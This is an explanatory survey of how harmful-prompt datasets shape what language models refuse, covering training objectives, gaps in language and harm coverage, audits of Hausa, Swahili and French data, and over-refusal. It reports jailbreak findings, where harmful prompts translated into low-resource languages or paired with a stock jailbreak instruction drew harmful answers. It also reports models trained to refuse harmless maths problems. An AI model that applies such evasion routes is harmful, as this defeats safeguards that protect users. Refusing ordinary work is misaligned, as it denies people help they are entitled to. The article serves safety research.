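# How the makeup of harmful-prompt datasets shapes what language models refuse

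## How does a model learn what to refuse from a set of prompts?

A harmful-prompt dataset is a collection of requests that the developer of a language model wants the model to decline or answer only in a safe way. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, a long first stage in which it is trained to make these predictions on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Pretraining doesn't give the model a consistent tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency afterwards, largely by training the model on examples that pair requests, such as those for help with fraud or harassment, with the answers they want it to give. What the model refuses therefore depends in part on which requests the developers collected.

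People write many of these requests by hand. Some are crowdworkers paid to chat with a model and provoke it into harmful output. This practice is called red teaming, and its purpose is to find failures and fix them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built its 2022 Helpful and Harmless dataset this way. Others are specialists. *LLM360 K2* (2025), the report on an open model, describes six expert annotators, each with a bachelor's degree, who wrote about 1,200 prompts to fit a list of more than 120 categories of harm. The developers then added public datasets.

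Language models write prompts too. For *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had a model replace the harmful phrases in 2,500 English prompts with blanks, translate the rest, and fill the blanks with harmful content for one set of prompts and harmless content for a matching set. This produced more than a million prompts in 44 languages. Many collections combine prompts from different kinds of sources. *WildGuard* (2024) introduced WildGuardMix, whose training part contains 86,759 items drawn from two machine-written sources, real users' chats, and earlier work by human annotators.

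Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open safety datasets that appeared up to December 2024. People wrote 70 of them by hand, and the writers were usually the researchers who published the dataset. Models generated all of the content in 21 of the 102 datasets from 2023 onwards. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their prompts from older ones, so a gap in one dataset can easily carry over to the next. The people who make these datasets are also a fairly narrow group. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, traced 107 red-teaming datasets and code repositories. Of these, 39 came from universities alone, 34 from universities working with companies, 19 from companies and 15 from open-source communities. All 22 of the makers and users they interviewed had a background in computer science.

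Researchers can use a set of harmful prompts to test a finished model, by sending it the prompts and recording its responses, or to train a model, which then learns from them. Most of the published work concerns testing. Röttger and colleagues classed 112 of their 144 datasets as meant for evaluation only. Researchers try to keep the two uses apart, because a model may do well on prompts it has already seen without having learned anything more general. Neuwinger and colleagues, for instance, kept every variant of a test prompt out of their training set.

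### Where the prompts enter training

The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on prompts paired with the desired answers. One pair might consist of a harmful prompt and a short refusal. The training software feeds both to the model and measures how much probability the model gave to each word of the refusal. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so it is close to zero if the model already gave every word a high probability, and it grows as the probabilities fall. The software then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss and moves on to the next pair. Nothing in the calculation marks which feature of the prompt made refusal the right answer, so the model can learn to link refusal to any feature that helps predict it.

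A model that trained only on such pairs could lower its loss by refusing everything, so developers mix in harmless prompts with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the combined objective as a weighted sum, which in words comes to:

total loss = α × (loss on harmful prompts paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless prompts paired with helpful answers)

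The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value puts more pressure on refusal. The amounts of data can be small. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a Brazilian-Portuguese model, used 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to harmless requests. It varied the share of general-purpose data in the mix from 10% to 60%. Earlier trial runs had suggested that this share mattered more than the absolute amount of any one type of data.

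Preference training often follows. Here each prompt comes with two answers, and the model learns to favour the better one, as people or another model have judged it. *QA-LIGN* (2025) gives a simple recipe for harmful prompts: the answer of a safety-trained Llama model is the preferred one, and the answer of a version without its safeguards is the rejected one. The training method in that case was direct preference optimisation, which minimises, for each pair,

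loss = −log σ(β × [gain of the preferred answer − gain of the rejected answer])

The "gain" of an answer is the rise in its log-probability since the start of this stage, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls as the model moves probability from the harmful answer to the refusal. Some developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers to the prompts and a scoring rule or a second model rewards the good ones. All of these stages train the model on refusal only in the situations that the prompts present.

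Most companies do not publish these mixtures, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 2,268,468 fine-tuning examples for the smaller of its two reasoning models, of which 89,642, or about 4%, are classed as safety. In the preference stage, safety accounts for 11,881 of 200,000 prompts, or about 6%. The safety prompts in both stages come from the same three public datasets, and not all are harmful requests, since one of the datasets, WildGuardMix, also includes harmless ones. For fine-tuning, the team reused the prompts it had selected for an earlier model family, Tülu 3, with new answers from another model. The preference pairs have no safety label. Whatever the topic, the preferred answer comes from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, so this stage teaches refusal only to the extent that the large model refuses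 better than the small one.

### Coverage

Coverage means which combinations of language, culture, kind of harm and wording a dataset contains, and how many examples it has of each. Culture is separate from language, because people in Mexico and Spain share a language but have different histories and insults. Neuwinger and colleagues' examples of culture-bound content are a local extremist movement, a historical atrocity and a slur against a particular community. The kind of harm ranges from fraud to self-injury to hate speech. Wording covers how a person makes the request, whether as a blunt command, a polite question, a piece of fiction or a conversation that reaches the request only after several turns. Such conversations get little attention, since 19 of the 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed worked on single messages.

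Even a large set of harmful prompts can leave many combinations of language, harm and wording without an example. Suppose a hypothetical developer cares about 10 languages, 12 kinds of harm and 5 styles of wording. That makes 10 × 12 × 5 = 600 combinations, or 1,800 if the developer also accounts for culture by including three countries for each language. The developer has 5,000 harmful prompts, and 95% of them are direct commands in English. Those 4,750 prompts cover only 12 of the 600 combinations, one for each kind of harm, with an average of about 396 prompts each. The remaining 250 prompts are spread over the other 588 combinations, an average of about 0.4 each. Even if each of the 250 covered a different combination, 338 combinations would have no example.

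If the same 5,000 prompts were spread evenly, each combination would have about eight. Giving each combination a hundred would take 60,000 prompts. Several interviewees in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also warned that a large count can mislead, because many prompts may differ by only a few words.

If the model refuses a harmful request in one of the 338 empty combinations, it is generalising, which means extending a pattern from its training examples to a new one. Researchers call such a request out-of-distribution because it differs from the training examples in some way, in this case in language or style.

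### Two rules that fit the same examples

It is harder to control which pattern the model extends. If the 250 atypical prompts in the example were left out, every harmful prompt would be an English command containing an openly alarming word. If the harmless prompts were everyday requests without such words, at least two rules would sort the training set without error.

| Request | In the training set? | "Refuse what is harmful" | "Refuse English commands with alarming words" |
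|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful English command with an alarming word | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Everyday harmless request in English | Yes | Answer | Answer |
| Harmful request in Swahili | No | Refuse | Answer |
| Harmful English question in mild words | No | Refuse | Answer |
| English command to "kill" a frozen computer program | No | Answer | Refuse |

Neither the training loss nor a test on prompts held out from the same collection distinguishes the two rules. With the 250 prompts back in, the second rule still gets 95% of the harmful prompts right. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They studied fields such as medical imaging and language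 processing, not refusal, and found that models differing only in the random numbers used at the start of training could perform equally well on the ordinary test but differently on tests that departed from it.

A real model may not follow either rule exactly, but there is evidence that models learn to associate refusal with incidental wording. Xue and colleagues used a model to remove the harmful part of harmful training prompts, leaving innocent requests in similar words. A Llama 3 model without safety training refused 3.6% of these requests before fine-tuning and 71.4% after it, with α at only 0.2. Refusal also spread well beyond close copies of the training prompts. After fine-tuning with a general-purpose set of harmless examples, the same model refused about 96% of a set of school maths problems, none of which it had refused before.

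Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, found the opposite error. They fine-tuned a Llama model of 8 billion parameters on as few as 800 harmful prompts with refusals, plus 2,500 helpful examples. The model handled plain harmful requests from other datasets well, but did badly when the requests were presented in four unfamiliar ways. When they sampled up to 128 answers to each prompt and counted only the best, the rate of successful attacks fell by 60% on average. They conclude that the model had the knowledge it needed, but that training on bare refusals had taught it superficial shortcuts instead of how to use that knowledge. Counting the best of 128 answers is a generous standard, since a model that refused only occasionally by chance would also do well. Their remedy is to train the model on written rules.

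### Mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that these gaps matter because pretraining uses a far larger and more varied body of text than safety training does. A model therefore has many abilities that safety training never covered, and it can understand and carry out requests that draw on them without having learned to refuse such requests. They called this mismatched generalisation. To test the idea, they wrote prompts meant to fall into this gap, and the leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, often answered them. The training data of those models was not public, so the claim that it lacked such prompts was a plausible inference.

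More pretraining extends a model's abilities, so the gap between those abilities and its safety training can grow unless developers widen the safety training to match. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem. Results from 2026 suggest that the gap varies widely between models. Neuwinger and colleagues gave 200 English test prompts to the 32-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 3.1, and it gave no harmful answers. When the same prompts were translated, it gave harmful answers 13.7% of the time. For Qwen3.5-27B, a Chinese model of similar size, the figures were 0.5% in English and 0.4% in translation.

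### Measuring refusal

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines. A high rate is good on harmful prompts, but on harmless ones it indicates over-refusal, which means declining requests the model should answer. Because a model that refuses everything scores 100% on both, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, subtract the rate on harmless prompts from the rate on harmful ones and call the difference selectivity.

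The harmful response rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. Developers often report its complement, the harmless response rate. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, up from 97.27% for its predecessor. The over-refusal rate was 0.08%, compared with 0.05% for the predecessor, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic again treated the two measures separately for Claude Opus 5 in 2026.

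A model's refusal rate and harmful response rate need not add up to 100%, because some answers are neither refusals nor harmful. Suppose a model gets 100 harmful prompts, refuses 60, answers 15 harmfully and produces irrelevant or garbled text for the other 25. Its refusal rate is 60% and its harmful response rate is 15%. A study that checks only for harmful content would count 85% of the responses as safe. Xue and colleagues instead look for stock phrases of apology and count every answer without one as a successful attack, which would put the attack success rate at 40%.

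The middle group can be large. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, audited non-harmful answers from four small models that had to reply in Chinese or Hindi after reading a web page. Only 40.0% were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model cited trouble with the language or gave an unusable answer. Under the grading rules in *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of African languages, an answer cannot get a high safety score if it avoids harm only because it is incoherent or misses the point. The grader is usually another language model, which also makes errors. The one that Aziz and colleagues used agreed with human readers on 92.5% of 600 answers and tended to label answers as refusals when they were not.

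### Resource tiers

Researchers comparing languages usually sort them into high, medium and low resource tiers by how much text exists in each. Developers seldom disclose how much of each language went into pretraining, so researchers use a public proxy, commonly a language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Aziz and colleagues define the tiers as follows.

| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Languages in their study |
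|---|---|---|
| High | Above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese |
| Medium | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian |
| Low | Below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba |

A language's tier can vary between studies. Nawal and colleagues use a different web collection and only two groups, and they put Hindi in the higher one. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), which made early use of the three tiers in safety testing, classifies Vietnamese as high-resource and Bengali as low-resource. Swahili is in the lowest group in all three studies. The tiers also describe only ordinary text, so a language can have millions of web pages but hardly any harmful prompts with refusals attached.

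## What do harmful-prompt datasets contain, and what do they leave out?

Most open safety datasets are only in English. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 144 and found that 113 of them, or 78.5%, were English-only. Another 10 are only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one dataset each. The remaining 16 combine English with other languages. One of these covers 106 languages, but its makers translated the test cases automatically from English. The other 143 datasets cover 31 languages in total.

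Only some of the 144 datasets in the review consist of harmful requests. Of the total, 78 cover safety in general or one aspect of it, 33 test for social bias, 23 concern moral and social values, and 10 serve other purposes. Only 6 datasets contain examples of good conversations made specifically for training. Developers who rely on public data will therefore often have to produce the desired answers separately, as the Olmo 3 team did when it paired old prompts with new answers from another model.

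Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, found a similar imbalance in what researchers study. They collected nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, all from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body. They discarded the 28% unrelated to language model safety and recorded which languages the rest covered. English-only papers rose from 6 in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while papers that covered any other language rose from 1 to 35. Papers in the second group made up a little under a quarter of the total in both 2023 and 2024, so the gap between the groups widened between those years because the whole field grew.

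Chinese came second to English, with about a tenth as many papers. Smaller languages usually appear only in papers that cover many languages. Afrikaans, for example, appears in a single paper, which covers about 30. Yong and colleagues also found that 50.6% of the English-only papers never name the language they studied, while every paper on other languages does. When a paper doesn't name its language, readers may easily assume that its results hold for all languages.

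*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) reviews 43 studies published between June 2021 and June 2025. Their datasets cover 111 languages, but very unevenly. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog appear in one each. Nearly 90% of the datasets include at least one language from the best-resourced of six classes, and 7.7% include one from the lowest class, whose languages have almost no digital text. Many of the datasets are machine translations of existing English benchmarks. Only 30% explicitly state that they include adversarial prompts, which are designed to get round a model's safeguards. For many of the others, the documentation does not show which styles of wording they cover.

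### An audit of one language at a time

A dataset that lists 14 languages may have thousands of carefully written prompts in one of them and a few hundred machine-translated ones in another. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, therefore examined each language's part of a dataset separately. They chose French as their high-resource language, Swahili as the middle one and Hausa, a major language of Nigeria and Niger, as the low-resource one. Swahili's share of Common Crawl would put it in the low tier, but they placed it in the middle because developers can find more safety datasets for it than for Hausa.

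The team filled in the same 31 fields for each slice, including how the items in that language came about, how many there are, which harms they cover, who labelled them, whether a native speaker reviewed them, and whether anyone can download them. They checked the entries against the original paper's methods section and per-language tables, then the online repository, and finally the released files. These checks changed several entries. Two datasets that seemed to contain native writing turned out to consist of English text that their makers had machine-translated.

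Three rules prevented double counting. A dataset counts once, however many slices it has. A study that retests existing prompts without releasing new data does not count as a dataset. A dataset made by merging and relabelling older ones counts once, and its items do not count again through their sources. Under these rules, 21 resources came to 20 datasets with 25 slices, of which 7 are in Hausa, 10 in Swahili and 8 in French. The third rule makes a large difference for Swahili, where counting the 101,014 items in one merged collection as new material would have roughly quadrupled the apparent amount of data.

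The team then rated each language on six kinds of gap.

| Gap | What the team looked for | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Translated or machine-written items, especially where a description implies native authorship | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Annotation | A low figure for agreement between annotators in that language, or no figure | Mixed | Severe | Moderate |
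| Access | Data that developers cannot download, or that has no clear licence | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Harm coverage | Kinds of harm without native data | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Reuse | The same text in several datasets | Mild | Severe | Mild |
| Measured quality | Scores from a single project that allow a comparison between languages | Partly below the project's threshold | Above the threshold | No comparison available |

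### Which harms have native data

To compare the kinds of harm, Onuoha and colleagues sorted each dataset's own labels into six categories. They adapted these from a list by the Trust and Safety Professional Association, a body for people who work in content moderation. In the table below, "native" means people wrote the items in that language or researchers collected them from its speakers. "Transcreated" means native speakers adapted a translation to their own culture.

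| Kind of harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Transcreated only | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native in part (incitement) | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Transcreated only | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated only | Native | Translated only |
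| **Kinds with native data** | **2 of 6** | **4 of 6** | **4 of 6** |

French and Swahili have the same total but share only hate speech and harassment. The other two French categories, self-harm and sexual content, both come from the Aya red-teaming set of about 900 French prompts. Swahili instead has misinformation and, in part, extremism. Hausa has no self-harm data of any origin. Onuoha and colleagues would fill the gaps in self-harm and sexual content first, because people often discuss these subjects in idioms and euphemisms that a translated English prompt will not contain.

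The native Hausa and Swahili data are less useful for teaching refusal than the table suggests. Almost all of them are social media posts, mostly from Twitter, with labels such as "hateful" or "abusive". Developers can use these posts to train a guard model, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, but the posts are not requests to a chatbot. The only natively written prompts in the Hausa slices are 14 test items by one author, which no other native speaker reviewed. They concern violence against individuals, which is outside the six harm categories. The Swahili slices have no natively written prompts for any of the six categories. The closest set, from Kenya's AI safety institute, tests whether AI agents help with fraud or leak private information, which are also outside the categories.

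Multi-turn conversations are even scarcer. All those covering the six harms in Hausa and Swahili come from one dataset, UbuntuGuard, produced by language models and a translation system. No dataset's Hausa portion is written in Ajami, the Arabic-based script that some people use for the language.

### Quality, reuse and agreement

UbuntuGuard also provides the audit's one controlled comparison, because it put Hausa and Swahili through the same steps. Experts wrote questions in English, language models turned these into safety policies and dialogues, and an automatic system translated the results. For each language, one native speaker then checked a sample of 20 pairs. An automatic measure scored translation quality, with 70 as the lowest acceptable score.

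| Material | Hausa | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policies | 66.37 | 93.30 |
| Dialogues | 93.31 | 96.99 |

The makers released the Hausa policies even though they fell below the threshold. The Hausa dialogues scored well, so the translation system could evidently handle the language, and the problem was the more formal and structured policy text. Onuoha and colleagues regard this as their strongest evidence because the makers treated both languages the same way. However, the evidence is a single automatic score on one kind of document, and it has no French counterpart.

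Swahili has more slices than French partly because its datasets overlap. AfriSenti contains tweets labelled for positive or negative sentiment, and PolitiKweli contains political tweets labelled for misinformation. AfriHate relabels material from both, along with an older corpus of Kenyan hate speech, and the merged collection of 101,014 items draws on the same three sources. The same pool of tweets therefore appears in four of the audited datasets, with different labels in each. Doing well on two of them does not amount to passing two independent tests, and a developer who trains a model on one and tests it on another may be testing it on text it has already seen. Several French benchmarks have a milder version of this problem because their prompts were translated from a common pool of English ones.

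Only six of the 25 slices have published figures for agreement between annotators. Most are versions of kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. For Hausa, the figures are 0.75 in AfriHate and 0.66 in AfriSenti, although the AfriSenti figure is for sentiment, not harm. For Swahili, they are 0.55 in AfriHate, 0.552 in the final round of the merged collection, and 0.13 in XTREMESPEECH, a set of passages containing hateful or inflammatory speech. For French, the figure is about 0.47, on a related measure, in a large training set called PolyGuardMix. Because the measures differ, small differences between these figures mean little.

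The lowest agreement figure comes from XTREMESPEECH, one of the more careful projects. It recruited local fact-checkers to sort passages into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech, a scale meant to work across several countries. Onuoha and colleagues infer that the categories did not match distinctions the annotators shared. That is plausible, but the passages may also have been hard to judge, and a single agreement figure cannot separate the two explanations. At least one other team had a good reason not to measure agreement. Doing so requires several people to read the same abusive posts, and the team wanted to limit that exposure.

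Some of the Hausa data are also hard to obtain. The NaijaOffens repository describes a dataset of 17,150 labelled tweets, but the folder that should hold them does not exist. Another Hausa dataset is available only on request, and its paper does not give its size. TukaBench has 986 Hausa prompts according to its paper, but the released files contain only 300. A developer who reads only the papers would overestimate how much Hausa data is available for training.

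### Where scarcity does not explain the gaps

A shortage of data in each language does not fully explain the gaps. It would make every gap widen from French to Swahili to Hausa, but only those in provenance and access do. Hausa has the least native coverage, but Swahili and French have equal amounts. French has no native misinformation data, whereas Swahili has some because local researchers responded to an election. Reuse is worst in Swahili, where several teams built on the same few collections, and agreement is also lowest there.

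The French datasets also have weaknesses. One dataset of 25,000 prompts, collected from French web pages, has toxicity scores from an automatic tool but no human judgements of harm. Four of the African-language slices deliberately include text that mixes the local language with English, as many speakers do, while none of the French slices include mixed text. Onuoha and colleagues conclude that resources limit how much a research community can produce, but that local priorities and existing collections influence what it produces. This explanation fits the cases they describe, but with only one language per tier, they cannot separate the effect of a tier from the history of a particular language.

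The ratings are less firm than the counts. One person rated each slice, and although the team discussed doubtful cases, nobody rated the full set a second time. The team says it rated harm coverage by the number of harms without native data, yet it rated Swahili "moderate" and French "mild" when both have two such harms. Native speakers did not check how the team sorted the original labels into six categories. The team found the datasets by following citations and running targeted searches, and it expects it missed some in Hausa and Swahili. It also describes NaijaOffens as dropped but counts it among the seven Hausa slices. Leaving it out would not change the table of harms, because other Hausa datasets cover the same harms.

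### Comparing kinds of harm across datasets

The six categories in the audit leave out much of what developers want a model to refuse, including help with fraud, drugs, weapons and hacking. Other lists are longer, but they don't match one another. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that datasets had between one and 44 categories, and that their makers used different names and definitions for similar harms. Adding up the categories of several datasets therefore doesn't show what they cover together.

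Researchers can get round this by relabelling every prompt using one list of categories. A common choice is AIR 2024, a list of 314 risks in four levels of detail, drawn from government regulations and company policies. In *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI*, Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) relabelled the 119,561 prompts in eight datasets using the 16 categories of the list's second level, plus one category for harmless prompts and one for other harms. Two of the datasets supply 85% of the prompts, and one of these, which deals entirely with sexual content, supplies 47% of the total. The prompts are for image generators, so the proportions don't carry over to language models, but they show how one large dataset can dominate a collection that seems to draw on many sources.

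*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) reports a still more lopsided distribution among general AI benchmarks. It matches benchmark questions to the four main systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and assigns 171,846 of them, or 88.2%, to harmful manipulation. Of these, 104,640 test whether a model makes false statements and 56,249 test for discriminatory bias, which leaves about 11,000 for everything else in the category. The 88.2% figure depends heavily on the decision to count false statements as manipulation.

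Sometimes the list of harm categories omits a situation entirely. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) examines the definitions of 174 categories from 17 safety taxonomies, classifiers, benchmarks and policies. Most concern what the model writes or what the user intends to do. Only 15 concern the user's own situation, and in 10 of those the source of the harm is the AI system. None covers ongoing harm to the user by another person. One child-safety framework has a category for domestic harm and neglect, but its definition sets out what the model must not say. A developer who collects prompts to fill these categories has no particular reason to include a child describing abuse at home. A bare refusal would usually be the wrong response to that child, so such an example would also be useful among the harmless prompts in the training data.

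*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only risks defined in advance. Another 33 are designed to find new examples of risks that researchers already expect. Only 72 (34%) have documentation that states which risks they don't cover. Only 36 distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones, and 14 of those include a reasoned basis for the distinction. Without such a distinction, a mild insult and instructions for a serious crime can carry the same weight in the final score.

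### How the makers choose prompts

Interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues help explain some of these patterns. Of the 22 people they spoke to, 12 had created red-teaming datasets and 10 had reused existing ones. Those who reused a dataset generally kept its definitions of harm. Some chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which made their results easier to compare with those papers.

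People also chose what to include within a dataset. One interviewee mostly took prompts about illegal acts, considering them more important and more straightforward than fake news about celebrities. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used test set, because the labels didn't match the interviewee's understanding of copyright. A third was building a new dataset on social stigmas. The team asked people about stigmas and read papers on them, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. This choice determines the dataset's cultural coverage before anyone writes a prompt.

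Some dataset makers set their categories in advance, and others derive them from the prompts they collect. One interviewee began with 22 categories, whereas another collected real users' conversations with a chatbot and then grouped them into six types of risk. Setting categories in advance makes it easy to check whether each one has examples, but it can miss harms that nobody anticipated. Deriving them from the data can catch those harms, but the grouping depends more on the researcher's judgement. Neither approach settles whether a prompt is harmful when standards differ between countries. One researcher working abroad was unsure whether to treat prompts about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home.

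Automatic filters also affect what a dataset contains. One interviewee used OpenAI's moderation tool to find suspicious prompts in collections of chats, then kept only those whose answers Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, classified as harmful. The dataset therefore reflects both tools' definitions of harm. It also over-represents the weaknesses of the models that answered the prompts, because it leaves out any request they refused. It is useful for finding failures, but it isn't a representative sample of the harmful requests people make.

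Repetition makes these datasets less varied than they appear. According to one interviewee, BeaverTails, a popular dataset, lists more than 100 harmful actions, but most of its sentences reword the same action. Another interviewee found the prompts in AdvBench, a common source for jailbreak tests, repetitive in both topic and phrasing.

Bavalatti and colleagues measure repetition by dividing the number of distinct word sequences in a dataset by the total number of sequences. When each sequence is a single word, two five-word prompts that differ in one word contain 10 words, 6 of them distinct, and score 0.6. Two prompts with no words in common score 1. The score tends to fall as a dataset grows, because common words recur, so it is best for comparing datasets of similar size. It also ignores meaning, so two prompts for the same harmful act in entirely different words would score 1. The team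 therefore also compares numerical representations of the prompts' meanings.

None of the 22 interviewees had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red teaming, although several thought such help would be useful. One pointed out that a specialist would have to judge whether instructions for making a poison gas were accurate. Most interviewees were academics, including 15 doctoral students. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part, so the interviews give little information about how large companies choose their prompts.

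### What developers disclose

The link between public datasets and training is clearest for open models such as Olmo 3. Its developers name the sources of its safety prompts, so anyone can check which languages and harms those sources lack.

Evidence about commercial models is less direct. Yong and colleagues looked at the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. Of the 24 with a published system report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 had reports that described multilingual safety training and red teaming. Yong and colleagues cite such work from Meta, Cohere and OpenAI and consider it limited in scope. Developers can do this training without describing it, so 5 is only a lower bound on the number of models that received it. A statement that multilingual training took place also doesn't show how many prompts each language had, which harms they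 covered, or whether people wrote them or a system translated them.

Röttger and colleagues examined what developers disclosed about testing in 29 model releases from before August 2024. Developers gave numerical safety results for 16 of them, and for 11 of those they used undisclosed proprietary test data. For Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3, the developers reported results only on such data. So several large developers had their own safety prompts beyond the public collections, though these figures cover testing rather than training, and the models are now old.

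A gap in public datasets may not exist in every company's training data, because companies can write prompts in-house, hire native speakers or draw on their users' conversations. An audit of public datasets therefore cannot show whether companies have filled the gap in Hausa self-harm data.

Onuoha and colleagues acknowledge this when they connect their audit to the behaviour of commercial models. They cite a 2026 study in which single translated prompts rarely got harmful answers in low-resource African languages, while attacks spread over several turns still often worked. They argue that this matches the public data, where native material in Hausa and Swahili is mostly single-turn and the only multi-turn material is synthetic. They call the match a correspondence, not a proven cause, and note that companies may have neglected multi-turn data because nobody had yet shown that such attacks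 worked. They don't discuss another weakness in the argument, which is that most of the native single-turn material consists of labelled tweets, and these may not teach a chatbot to refuse a request.

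## How far does refusal trained mainly in English carry over to other languages?

An obvious way to test whether refusal learned mostly from English prompts carries over is to translate harmful prompts into other languages. Two teams did this in 2023 with OpenAI's models of the time, and both got more harmful answers in languages with little data than in English. Those models are now outdated, but later papers still use the figures as a baseline, sometimes incorrectly.

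### Translated prompts in 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench into 12 languages with Google Translate. They sent the English originals and the translations to GPT-4 and sorted the answers by hand. The table shows some of the results.

| Language | Harmful answers | Refusals | Unclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|
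| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

The best-known figure from this work, 79%, is the share of prompts that got a harmful answer in at least one of the four low-resource languages (the last four rows of the table). It is higher than any figure in the table. The same count gives 22% for four medium-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource ones. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, compares the 79% with a rate of under 15% for high-resource languages, but the 15% is an upper limit for each language separately. The combined figure describes the risk from an attacker who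 can try several languages, so it overstates how often a Zulu speaker would have received a harmful answer.

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* introduced the MultiJail dataset, for which native speakers translated 315 English prompts into nine languages. The researchers sent the prompts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5's harmful response rate was 0.6% in English and averaged 4.3% in high-resource languages, 11.3% in medium-resource languages and 14.9% in low-resource languages. For GPT-4, the figures were 1.0%, 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2%. Rates also varied a good deal within these groups. Among the low-resource languages, GPT-3.5's rate was 28.3% in Bengali but 7.9% in Swahili, which was lower than the 18.1% in Thai, a medium-resource language.

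The same paper contains a much higher figure for Swahili, 83.5%, from a separate test in which the team added a popular English jailbreak instruction to every translated prompt. With that instruction, GPT-3.5 also gave harmful answers to 72.1% of the English prompts, so the use of Swahili accounts for only a small part of the 83.5%. The differences between the tiers also nearly disappeared, with averages between 79% and 82%.

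### Single prompts in newer models

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested seven commercial models on MultiJail in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Harmful response rates to single prompts were mostly below 10%. Only DeepSeek-V3 exceeded that, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Marx and Dunaiski contrast this with the 83% for Swahili in 2023 and conclude that better safeguards have made plain translation ineffective as a jailbreak.

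The right comparison is with the 2023 test without a jailbreak instruction, where the Swahili rates were already 7.9% and 6.4%, so there is no clear sign of improvement in Swahili. Improvement in Zulu is more likely, since GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of Zulu prompts in 2023, though those prompts came from AdvBench and not MultiJail.

The sample is also small, at 47 prompts. Marx and Dunaiski translated each prompt back into English and kept it only if it scored well above the average for its language on three automatic measures of similarity to the original. If a model answers five of 47 prompts harmfully, its true rate of harmful answers could plausibly be from about 5% to 23%. English had the lowest rate for every model. A statistical test did not find that language affected the rate, but with so few prompts that is weak evidence of no effect. The models, including GPT-4o, Claude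 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from 2024 and early 2025.

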